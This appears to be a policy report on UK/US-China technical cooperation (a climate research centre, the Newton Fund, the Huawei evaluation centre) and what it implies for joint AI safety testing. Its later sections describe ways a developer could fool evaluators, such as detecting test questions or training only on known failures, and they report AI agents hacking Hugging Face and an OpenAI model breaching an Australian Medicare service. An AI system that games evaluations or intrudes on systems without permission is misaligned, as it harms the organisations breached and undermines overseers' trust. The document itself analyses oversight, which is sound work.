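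The centre closed under Joe Biden, even though he wanted to do more about climate change than Trump had. The buildings consortium's programme ran until 2021. Lewis blames politics, especially in Washington. At a Wilson Center discussion of her research, she said that work stalls at lower levels when leaders do not signal that climate cooperation matters. Her explanation fits the timing, since the second phase was ending and someone would have had to defend a third in public.

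The protocol did not require the centre to close. It ran for ten years and then renewed automatically for five years at a time, provided the 1979 science agreement was still in force, as it was in 2019. Either government could cancel the protocol with 90 days' notice, but projects already approved were supposed to keep their funding until their planned end. A similar clause could protect an AI project from a sudden dispute, but it would not oblige either government to start new work.

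The U.S. Department of Energy's database now lists its protocol as expired, without giving a date. If neither side had cancelled it earlier, its next renewal would have been due on 17 November 2024, long after the research had ended and while the 1979 agreement was lapsed.

Lewis returned to the centre in a 2023 book that compares it with Danish and Brazilian centres in China. She argues that governments have decades of experience designing such partnerships and can manage risks to intellectual property if they address them at the start. The US-China centre supports this only in part, because its rules reassured companies but did not persuade many of them to share the intellectual property they already owned.

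In a review of Lewis's *Cooperating for the Climate*, Zikun Yang of the University of Cambridge accepts that the centre helped wider climate negotiations, but objects that the book does not examine failed collaborations. Without such cases, it is hard to tell whether the Technology Management Plan made the centre work as well as it did, or whether the support of two presidents would have been enough with a much simpler contract.

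## British and Chinese climate science and the Newton Fund

In 2014 British and Chinese government scientists began a joint programme called the Climate Science for Service Partnership China. It is still running, whereas the Clean Energy Research Center closed after about a decade despite the backing of two presidents. The climate scientists had less to protect than Ford or Dow, because the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, loses nothing if China gets better at predicting floods.

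Britain first paid for the partnership through a fund drawn from its aid budget, and aid rules kept AI out of that fund. Britain later replaced the aid money, but it also agreed with China to focus joint research on four fields, which do not include AI.

### How the partnership works

The Met Office signed a memorandum with the China Meteorological Administration in the 1990s and another with the Institute of Atmospheric Physics in Beijing in 2013. But there was little money for joint research, and few of the scientists knew each other. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2015), recalled that the partnership started with "a few scientists in a room" who wondered what they could do with a modest investment. In December 2013 the British prime minister announced the Newton Fund's China programme, and the climate partnership became its largest project. More than 40 experts met in Beijing the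 following April to plan the work, according to the Beijing Climate Centre.

Tetra Tech, a consultancy, examined the partnership for the British business department in BEIS's *Partner Country Case Study* (2022). It describes five packages of work:

1. collecting climate data and finding out what caused past extremes
2. studying how global climate patterns affect extreme weather in particular regions
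3. predicting the climate of East Asia
4. improving the computer models behind all of this
5. turning the results into "climate services", which a city planner or dam operator can use.

Chinese researchers co-led the work, so a British scientist who joined had what one interviewee called an "instant counterpart". Co-leadership was a simple substitute for the years of acquaintance that Hecker's contacts at Mianyang had depended on.

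Britain spent about £7.5 million on the fifth package between 2014 and 2021. Of this, £400,000 paid for a tool that shows planners how heat and flooding might affect a city's railways and roads in 30, 50 and 100 years. The engineering firm Arup designed it with officials from Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen. Arup was still testing the tool when the evaluators, Tetra Tech, finished their interviews in January 2021, so they could not judge the tool's effect.

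According to the Met Office's *Climate Science for Service Partnership (CSSP) China*, the partnership has published around 600 peer-reviewed studies, "many" of them written jointly by British and Chinese scientists. It has also trained more than 100 early-career scientists, according to the Met Office (2025). But some Chinese researchers told evaluators that their institution's rules on matched funding kept them from making long visits to Britain.

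### A rainfall forecast for the Yangtze

Millions of people live beside the Yangtze and its tributaries, which flood in some summers. Dam operators can prepare by partly emptying reservoirs before the rain comes, but they lose water and electricity if it then stays dry. A forecast several weeks or months ahead helps them decide whether to release water.

According to the Met Office's *Seasonal rainfall forecasting*, researchers found in late 2015 that the Met Office's seasonal forecasting system could predict how the region's monsoon rainfall varies from year to year. Much of this predictability comes from El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. A strong El Niño tends to bring heavy rain to the Yangtze basin the following summer.

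The researchers turned the finding into a trial service within months. In 2016 they sent forecasts to the China Meteorological Administration, which advises the operators of the Three Gorges Dam and other water managers. The forecasts gave decision-makers across the basin more confidence, according to *Seasonal forecasts of the summer 2016 Yangtze River basin rainfall* (2017). However, this first test was fairly easy, because the previous winter's El Niño had been very strong and anyone who knew about the link would have expected a wet summer.

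The first version took rainfall directly from the Met Office's model. A later version used the model to predict an index of the East Asian summer monsoon, because such models predict large wind patterns better than rain over one river basin. The scientists then converted the index into rainfall:

forecast rainfall = a + b × predicted monsoon index

They chose a and b by comparing past values of the index with observed rainfall. This let them forecast rainfall separately for the upper and lower parts of the basin, up to at least three months ahead. Water managers had asked for more regional detail and earlier warning, and they received a forecast for summer 2019 in early February that year.

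Three months before the summer of 2020, the system confidently and correctly forecast above-average rain. But the total was above the forecast's 95 per cent prediction interval, the range that should contain the true figure 19 times out of 20. One miss does not prove that the range was too narrow. Still, dam operators most need to know about summers this wet, and the forecast did not predict how wet this one would be.

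No one has shown how much damage the forecasts prevented. But the Chinese service used British output in its own work and kept receiving it for years, which is better evidence that the cooperation was useful than a count of papers. The Chinese side also remained responsible for the official forecast. A joint AI evaluation could work similarly, with both governments sharing a test and each using the results to decide for itself what to do about a model.

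### What Britain gained

Chinese climate data helped the Met Office improve how its models represent the monsoon, which few scientists outside China had studied closely. Better knowledge of East Asia also improves forecasts elsewhere, since the climate is a global system. In its National Flood Resilience Review, the British government used a technique from the partnership to estimate the present risk of record-breaking weather.

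China's gains went beyond rainfall forecasts. One interviewee said that Shanghai had updated its city plan based on the partnership's research. Tetra Tech also saw an embassy email indicating that China's National Climate Centre had used joint findings in briefings for the offices that serve the Chinese cabinet and the Communist Party's Central Committee. The centre's director-general, Lianchun Song, said that climate services in China had widely applied the results, according to the University of Reading's *#PlanetPartners*. Song was speaking as a partner, but the email partly supports his claim.

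The scientists also look for errors in both British and Chinese climate models by comparing simulations with observations. This part of their work is the most like a joint AI evaluation, because each side lets the other study its model's weaknesses. Both can check their findings against observed weather. AI evaluators often lack such an independent check, for example in testing whether a model would deceive its users when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. Unlike many AI companies, the weather services also have no investors who might sell their shares if a foreign partner finds a fault.

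### Matched funding and antibiotics

The Newton Fund was a British programme that funded research with 17 countries and counted as development aid. Its partners had to match the British contribution, with money or in kind. The joint fund with China started in 2014 and covered agriculture, climate, energy, health, the natural environment and cities. More than 120 British and 260 Chinese institutions took part.

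Matched funding gave each side a say in what was studied and a reason to care about the results. But the British and Chinese funders worked to different financial years, so some teams had no money when they needed to hire staff.

Antibiotic resistance was one of the fund's subjects. Farmers in many countries have given healthy animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. The drugs kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones, which can spread to people. Three British research councils put £4.5 million into joint work with China on resistance, and China later banned antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed.

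It isn't clear how much the research influenced the ban. BEIS's evaluators write in their summary that it "contributed" to the ban, but later that it "resulted in" one. The weaker claim is safer. They learned about the link from interviews, which also suggest that the research reached the government because the Chinese scientist who held the grant knew the official responsible for the policy. A less well-connected scientist with the same findings might have had no effect.

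Another project, led by Newcastle University and a Chinese agricultural research centre, used satellite images and sensors to help family farms waste less fertiliser. It produced at least 48 publications and a portable crop sensor that more than 150 users in 15 provinces adopted. Britain contributed about £1.3 million and China 3 million yuan, plus staff and facilities.

Interviewees reported no major problems with intellectual property. The partners had consulted the British embassy's specialist early and written down the arrangements for each project. But few of these projects involved companies with as much to lose as the carmakers in the Clean Energy Research Center.

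The evaluation has some weaknesses. Tetra Tech interviewed 21 people and looked closely at only three projects. It could not interview anyone at China's main science funder, the National Natural Science Foundation, although it makes claims about how the Newton Fund changed that organisation. Many interviewees had received or managed the money they were asked about. Tetra Tech rated its own evidence as having gaps, and it set out to measure development results, not security risks.

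### Aid rules and the end of aid

Aid has to serve the development of the country that receives it, so the Met Office checked its plans against the aid rules and revised some of the plans. One interviewee thought the partnership could have benefited Britain more if it had been designed for both countries from the start.

Almost all the strategic British funding for research with China counted as aid, and the aid rules also excluded basic science, advanced manufacturing and advanced topics such as AI. Universities could still work on AI together, but they had to find the money elsewhere. Some Chinese partners were dissatisfied, and interviewees worried that talk of "helping" China sounded condescending. The worry was reasonable, since China spent 2.19 per cent of its national income on research and development in 2018, compared with Britain's 1.72 per cent.

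Uncertainty about British funding was a further problem. Ministers postponed decisions about the fund's future during the pandemic, so British scientists could not tell their Chinese colleagues whether the work would continue. One interviewee said that academics may stay friends but "they follow the money".

The Newton phase of the climate partnership has ended. CEDA, a British data archive, lists it as completed in *UK and China Research and Innovation Partnership Fund*. The Met Office now pays for its share of the partnership through the International Science Partnerships Fund. In November 2025 a British minister listed China among the countries where this fund spends non-aid money (Parallel Parliament, *Science*, 2025).

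The partnership survived partly because it had a large group of scientists, two permanent public institutions on the Chinese side and a product that people used every year, so a new funder had something to continue. The rule that had kept AI out ended with the aid, but by then Britain had a different reason for caution.

### Tighter research security

British officials worry about cyber-attacks, espionage and scientists who train in Britain and take sensitive knowledge home. A witness described these threats to the UK Parliament, citing repeated warnings from the intelligence services. At another parliamentary hearing, a Professor Smith said that banning all work with Chinese scientists would have a negative effect on leading British research. Britain has tried to avoid such a ban by controlling particular people, technologies and deals.

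Times Higher Education's *Vallance targets ‘mutually beneficial’ research with China trip* (2025) names three of the main controls. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires students and researchers from most countries, including China, to get a certificate before coming to Britain for advanced work in subjects that could help someone build weapons. The government extended it from students to researchers in 2021. Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, so a scientist may need a licence to email a design to a colleague abroad.

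The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine a purchase or licence and block it or set conditions. It covers universities' inventions as well as companies. In July 2022 ministers published an order stopping the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, because the technology could have military uses. This was the first deal they blocked under the Act. That year Imperial College London also decided to close two research centres sponsored by Chinese aerospace organisations, after the government refused it export licences.

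These cases concerned technology with fairly clear military uses, and they did not affect the climate partnership. The Newcastle farming project is a harder case. Its partners included the China Academy of Space Technology, which builds satellites, and the team developed software to analyse satellite images. Such software can help farmers find failing crops, but it might also help an army study terrain. There is no sign that the project did any harm, but a similar proposal would probably face more questions now.

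Universities can ask the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team about such a proposal. Its advisers had more than 3,800 contacts with over 155 research institutions between March 2022 and November 2025, according to the UK government's *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China*. That is about 25 per institution, so universities evidently use the service, but the figure doesn't show how many projects they changed or abandoned as a result.

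The British government also says less in public than the US government about which Chinese universities it distrusts. A foreign office minister, asked in November 2026 about state control of Chinese universities, said the government does not routinely comment on the status of foreign institutions and weighs the risks of each contact (UK Parliament, *China and Hong Kong*, 2026). This is more flexible than the Pentagon's list of 130 institutions, but it makes planning harder because a British team may not know whether a partner is acceptable until it has designed the project.

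### Ministers meet again

British and Chinese science ministers are supposed to meet every two years in a joint commission. Before 2025, they had last met in person in 2018 and held a virtual meeting in 2021, according to PoliticsHome's *UK And China Set To Hold Talks On Science In Beijing Next Month*. They next met on 11 November 2025, when the British science minister, Patrick Vallance, went to Beijing to see China's vice-minister, Chen Jiachang.

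Climate was an obvious subject on which to resume cooperation. The London think tank Chatham House (2025) had argued in January that Britain and China should work together more closely because the United States was likely to do less about climate change under Donald Trump. On a visit to Beijing that month, the British finance minister, Rachel Reeves, had committed to continuing climate cooperation.

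The two ministers agreed to focus joint research on four fields, which the UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025) sets out:

- climate change and the environment
- planetary science and astronomy
- health
- agriculture and food.

They noted that national security and legislation will rule out government support for some subjects even within these fields, but did not name those subjects. On climate, they approved work on sustainable cities and on the links between climate and health, and discussed a possible joint call for research proposals. The statement gives no budget or date for the call and creates no legal obligations.

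The list does not include AI, although Britain had invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two years earlier. The British government said it supports work that stands to benefit Britain and that other areas "pose more risk". It did not mention AI in particular, but because AI is not on the list, a joint AI evaluation has no obvious place in the official programme. British universities are independent and may still work on AI with Chinese colleagues if they comply with the security rules.

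Some AI work may be possible within the permitted fields. The Met Office says that machine learning plays a growing role in the climate partnership and that working together helps its scientists keep up with new methods. Government scientists from the two countries could therefore compare how well AI systems predict typhoons. They would learn something about testing AI, but not how to tell whether a general-purpose model acts as its users intend.

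### The agreements of 2026

The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, visited Beijing in January 2026. *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, reported that he and his hosts agreed to establish a high-level partnership on climate and nature and to resume a security dialogue. The climate scientists may benefit from this political attention, as the Clean Energy Research Center did while Obama and Xi were negotiating on emissions.

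AI appeared in an official agreement that November, but under education. On 24 November the two countries' education ministers held their first formal talks in nine years and signed a framework agreement covering nine areas, from nursery schools to universities. *中英签署新的教育领域合作框架协议* (周 and 郝, 2026) lists digital and AI education as one of those areas. The University of Bath's *Vice-Chancellor joins UK delegation at UK-China Education Summit* (2026) reports that the ministers signed the five-year agreement during the first British-Chinese education summit in China for a decade.

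China's education minister, Huai Jinpeng, went a little further in a speech to university leaders that day, proposing that British and Chinese universities jointly research serious diseases, climate change and responsible uses of AI (高, 2026, *中英大学校长对话会在京举行*). His British counterpart, Lucy Powell, spoke about AI as a teaching aid and about its safe use by young people.

Huai's proposal is broad enough to include research on whether AI systems are safe to use, and universities could take it up without waiting for the science ministers to change their list. But the speech provided no funding, and Huai discussed AI mainly in connection with education. A British university that wanted to test a Chinese model would still need a funder, a willing developer and perhaps an export licence.

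## The Huawei evaluation centre in Britain

From 2010, British engineers tested equipment made by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, with access to its source code. They worked in Banbury, Oxfordshire, at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which Huawei owned and paid for. Of the past technical work between Britain and China, this was the most like testing an AI model with the developer's help. The engineers found hundreds of faults, but for years they could not confirm that the code they examined was the code running in British networks.

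This was an inspection rather than joint research. Huawei wanted to sell equipment, and the British government wanted to know whether it was safe.

### Why Huawei paid for the centre

BT, which runs much of Britain's telecommunications network, told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in supplying equipment for a £10 billion upgrade. The two companies signed a contract in 2005, but officials did not raise the security question with ministers until 2006. The parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) tells this history and strongly criticises the officials. In 2008 Britain's domestic intelligence agency told the committee that China might, in theory, exploit weaknesses in Huawei's equipment to get into BT's network and spy.

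BT had negotiated extra safeguards in its contract with Huawei. When other network operators also bought from the company, the government wanted similar protection for them and persuaded Huawei to open the centre in November 2010. Huawei had a commercial reason to agree, because British scrutiny could help it win over governments that distrusted it.

In January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all British nationals employed by Huawei. The director, a former deputy director of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, controlled hiring, pay and the budget. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they received it, which typically took six months.

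The committee was surprised to learn that Huawei, rather than GCHQ, ran the centre. It called this "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. GCHQ replied that Huawei's own employees could use the company's internal database of faults and had more influence over its engineers than outsiders would have.

In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the national security adviser, Kim Darroch, agreed with GCHQ that the centre's staff should remain Huawei employees. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. But Darroch recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior managers and that a new board oversee the centre.

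### The oversight board

The board first met in 2014. Its chair was Ciaran Martin, later head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on computer security. A senior Huawei executive was his deputy, and the other members came from government, the network operators and the centre itself. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed.

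Each year the board commissioned two checks. The NCSC reviewed whether the staff were technically competent, and the accountants Ernst & Young examined whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The board then sent its report to the national security adviser and published it. Its members, including Huawei executives, unanimously agreed the reports of 2018 to 2021, which severely criticised Huawei's products.

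Ernst & Young found only small problems with the centre's independence. In 2019 Huawei was late with 5 of the 30 hardware deliveries and 3 of the 27 software deliveries the centre had requested, and one of these delays held up a review. Three reports on minor faults also reached Huawei before the centre had formally sent them to the NCSC or the operators. The accountants left it to the NCSC to judge the quality of the testing.

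### How the engineers tested equipment

The NCSC, the operators and the centre agreed on each year's list of products to examine, and the NCSC had the final say. It wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The engineers studied some products on their own and others in copies of the operators' networks, which they kept in the building. British security officials and Huawei's headquarters had both approved the building, so Huawei could store all its source code there.

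Source code, the version of a program that people write and read, helps a tester find mistakes that would be hard to notice from outside. But GCHQ had warned that nobody could read more than a million lines and be sure of finding everything, so the engineers wrote tools to scan the equipment's software and show them where to look.

A common mistake was failing to check the length of incoming data before storing it in memory. If a program with this flaw reserves space for 100 characters and an attacker sends 200, the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and the attacker may be able to crash the equipment or take control of it. The engineers also found weak encryption and default passwords.

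When the centre's staff found a fault, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a fault was serious enough to matter nationally, they could withhold the details from Huawei until the operators had protected themselves, as happened in 2019. Accepting this was a real concession by Huawei, because GCHQ also spies on foreign communications and Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries. The company had to trust that GCHQ would use what it learned only for defence.

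### Matching the code to the network

Telecommunications equipment doesn't run source code directly. Software tools first translate it into a binary, a file that the machine can run. Huawei did this in China, so the engineers in Banbury could study perfectly good source code while the operators ran something else. To rule this out, they tried to establish what the NCSC calls binary equivalence:

1. Huawei gives the centre the complete source code and the tools that turn it into a binary.
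2. The engineers build the binary themselves in Banbury.
3. They compare it with the version Huawei has officially released.
4. They look for an innocent explanation for every difference, such as a date that the tools insert automatically.
5. They check that the operators have installed the same version.

The engineers first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's staff had been sending them only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished sending it in 2017, three months early. The new packages all contained more code than the old ones.

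Huawei also could not reliably reproduce its own binaries. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes a trial with four products from different parts of the company. After much work by both sides, the engineers could build one of them repeatedly from source code, but no British operator could use that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

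The main cause was untidiness, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The computers that built the software still held files from earlier jobs. Some tools gave different results from the same code, or behaved differently depending on the computer's settings. Components with the same version number could contain different code. A dishonest supplier could hide a change among these inconsistencies, but they did not show that anyone had done so.

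The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the engineers finally verified eight builds in 2019. Huawei promised to make this possible for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. But its staff still did the work as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that they would keep it up. Even a perfect match would only have shown that the engineers had examined the right code, which could still be full of mistakes.

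### What the engineers found

In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it could offer "only limited assurance". This table gives the board's main conclusions from 2018 on, including those in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

| Year of testing | Product evaluations | Main conclusion |
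|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Limited assurance, because of the unmatched code and ageing software from another company |
| 2018 | 39 | "Serious and systematic defects" and no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Limited progress, and significantly more faults than in 2018 |
| 2020 | 24 | Good progress on specific faults, but "no overall improvement" in quality |

The pandemic accounts for much of the fall in evaluations in 2020, since the engineers could do their core work only inside the building. The NCSC attributed the rise in faults in 2019 to better testing and some badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse.

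The best evidence of poor engineering comes from two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. If someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy. The newer software had only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

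Huawei's own rules required programmers to use functions that check the length of data before copying it. On one circuit board that handled data from outside, the engineers counted more than 8,400 calls to safe functions and about 1,200 to unsafe ones. Some programmers had even given an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so a reviewer who searched for the unsafe name would have missed it. The NCSC suspected these programmers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

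Officials learned a lot by choosing their own examples. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei's staff explained how they kept track of software components. The officials then picked OpenSSL and asked to see the live records. The records showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known flaws.

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software. A year later the NCSC said it had still seen no credible plan. In 2019 the engineers found critical faults in equipment for fixed-line connections. Huawei fixed them on time, but also added a command that could switch off other defences. By the end of 2020 it had fixed all the faults the centre had reported and made considerable progress in replacing an outdated operating system.

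The NCSC wrote in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference", and blamed poor basic engineering and security practice. That judgement covers only the faults the engineers found, and those they missed could still include a deliberate weakness. Careless faults are also dangerous, because Chinese spies, other governments and criminals can exploit them.

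### The decision of July 2020

At the start of 2020 the British government still thought it could manage the risk from Huawei. The NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep the company out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to limit it to 35 per cent of the base stations and traffic in each operator's 5G network. The reasons for treating Huawei as high risk included its poor engineering, a Chinese law under which the state could order it to harm Britain, and China's record of cyber-attacks.

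In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The effect was limited at first because Huawei had stockpiled components and could replace many American chips with its own designs. In May 2020 the American government extended the restrictions to chips that other companies made for Huawei with American technology. In an analysis that July, the NCSC described two problems this caused for the centre.

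One problem was legal. Huawei's British subsidiary, which owned the centre, was on the Entity List, so the new rule could stop Huawei from sending equipment and binaries to Banbury. Huawei and the NCSC solved this on 1 November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

The American rules meant that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips, or make chips with new tools that nobody outside the company had tested. The centre's engineers would then have to examine the tools as well as the products. The National Cyber Security Centre thought it would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the new equipment. It also expected the Americans to tighten the rules again if Huawei found a way round them.

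On 14 July the government banned Huawei from supplying new 5G equipment from 31 December 2020 and ordered the removal of all its equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Huawei had asked for time, and its British vice-president, Jeremy Thompson, told a parliamentary committee that the company had coped with the first sanctions without interruption to supply, according to Verdict, a technology news site.

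The sanctions explain the timing much better than the centre's findings do, since the government had known about Huawei's poor engineering for at least two years. The findings still mattered because they gave the NCSC little confidence that Huawei could redesign its products safely, but they don't explain why existing equipment had to be removed. The NCSC's advice that July still covered existing 5G equipment and didn't require its removal, so ministers went further than the advice.

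### Did the centre work?

The NCSC argued, with good reason, that finding so many problems showed the system was working. Operators received detailed warnings, Huawei repaired many faults, and officials knew enough about the equipment to direct repairs themselves in an emergency. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain may have examined Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's.

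It is also hard to say how Huawei compared with its competitors, because no similar centre published their faults. GCHQ pointed out that every manufacturer has some. The board showed that Huawei fell short of good industry practice and its own rules, but its reports do not compare Huawei with other suppliers.

Critics thought the centre made an unsafe supplier look respectable. Eric Priezkalns, a commentator on telecommunications risk, wrote that Huawei had accepted the centre because it hoped to profit in rich countries. He also complained that people with a financial interest in Huawei kept calling for a consensus on security that would ensure nobody ever rejected the company. The trade press was less harsh, though *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* concluded that the change of policy implied the earlier position had "flimsy foundations".

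The critics are more convincing about the early years. The board gave a favourable verdict in 2016, although the engineers had already failed to match the code and still did not have all of it. A buyer who relied on that verdict would have been too confident.

After 2018 the reports are very unlikely to have helped Huawei's sales. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Skadden, called the 2019 report the most detailed public statement of concern by any government and said it supported American warnings. Huawei had paid for the work that produced this evidence against it, and other companies may have concluded that it is safer not to let inspectors in.

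### What carries over to AI

The matching problem is easier with AI in one way, because testers can compare digital fingerprints of the files that hold a model's parameters, without rebuilding anything. But even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different fingerprint. Developers often compress a model by rounding its parameters so it can run on cheaper computers. The compressed model may behave almost identically, or it may have lost some of its safety training, and the fingerprint can't show which. Testers would have to decide which differences are harmless, as the engineers in Banbury did with binaries.

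The parameters are also only part of what people use. A chatbot has hidden instructions, filters that block some answers, and perhaps tools for searching the web or running programs. A developer can change any of these without changing the parameters. Developers usually run the whole system on their own computers, where outsiders see only the answers. Outsiders could compare the tested system's answers with the public one's, but answers vary by chance, and a dishonest developer could recognise the test questions and send them to the tested system.

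Tracing a model back to its origins is harder still. The equivalent of rebuilding Huawei's software would be to train the model again from the same data, which can be very expensive and may not give exactly the same result. So although a fingerprint can confirm that testers have the right model, it can't show how the developer trained it.

Huawei corrected the faults that the engineers reported, but the overall quality of its software stayed poor. An AI developer could likewise train a model to give good answers to the questions it failed, without making it safer in general. Testers would need to keep some questions secret and write new ones for each version of the model.

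Other parts of the method would be less useful. An engineer can point to the line of code that causes a fault, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way, so AI testers rely more on watching what the model does. A two-year cycle would also be far too slow for models that developers replace within months.

To win British customers, Huawei let the centre examine its code. This bargain may be the hardest part of the arrangement to copy, because some AI developers would lack that motive. Testers can examine open-weight models without such a bargain, since anyone can download and run them, but they would need one for models that are closed or not yet public. The arrangement also gave Chinese engineers no matching access to British products, which a Chinese partner in a joint evaluation would probably ask for.

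## Contacts on AI safety between China and the West since 2023

China, the United States and Britain have discussed the dangers of AI at summits since 2023. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a dialogue on the subject and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. But there is no public sign that the Chinese government has tested a model jointly with the American or British government. Researchers have mostly produced joint statements, and the experiments they have run together were ordinary academic work.

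### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, although some British politicians objected. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

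On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing new models before and after their release. China, which had helped to describe the dangers of AI, was not in that group.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China did not join the ministerial statement, but the Beijing company Zhipu AI signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI and Google. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit's statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Countries sign or reject such texts for many reasons, so these decisions are weak evidence of whether they would take part in a joint test.

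Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides announced no results and held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence agreement set out a useful principle but no means of checking compliance. It also leaves open how far either military may rely on AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, which could greatly influence a human decision.

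### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to launch new talks, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that they had not formalised the idea. Perhaps the leaders agreed in principle and left the arrangements for later. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

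Relations over AI worsened during the summer. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, that is, by training a model on another model's answers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

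There was also a new reason to talk. In July, about 700 AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models, and a similar attack on a Chinese company could easily look like an American government operation.

On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Linking AI to trade gives senior officials regular occasions to discuss it, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

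Xi visited Washington later that week. As he left, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), which noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released a fact sheet late that night, and China published its own version on Saturday, 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

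The American and Chinese texts agree on the main points. The two countries are establishing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and will set up a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same date as the Chinese text.

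The two sides' texts use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese text still calls it AI. The difference is probably just branding, but the officials who run the channel will need to know whether it covers every AI system or only the most capable ones.

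ABC News reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though a hack by an AI system could require both.

### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government has publicly defined which incidents it should report to the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they have not explained who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

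Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. Soon after the state visit, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed them in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Chinese participants in the negotiations had told the account that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggested that the two sides first agree on definitions of "major risk" and of a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to include, and what happens if one side fails to report.

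Deciding which incidents the rule should cover could be difficult. The United States would have had to report the Hugging Face hack if the rule covered any AI system that breaks into another organisation's computers without permission, but might not have if it covered only attacks on the other country. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them carefully, while a high one could delay the first alert until a crisis.

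Governments also have to find out about an incident before they can report it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A US-China channel would not have sped up the warning unless OpenAI had first told the US government. A 24-hour reporting deadline agreed between the US and China would achieve little without domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to the government.

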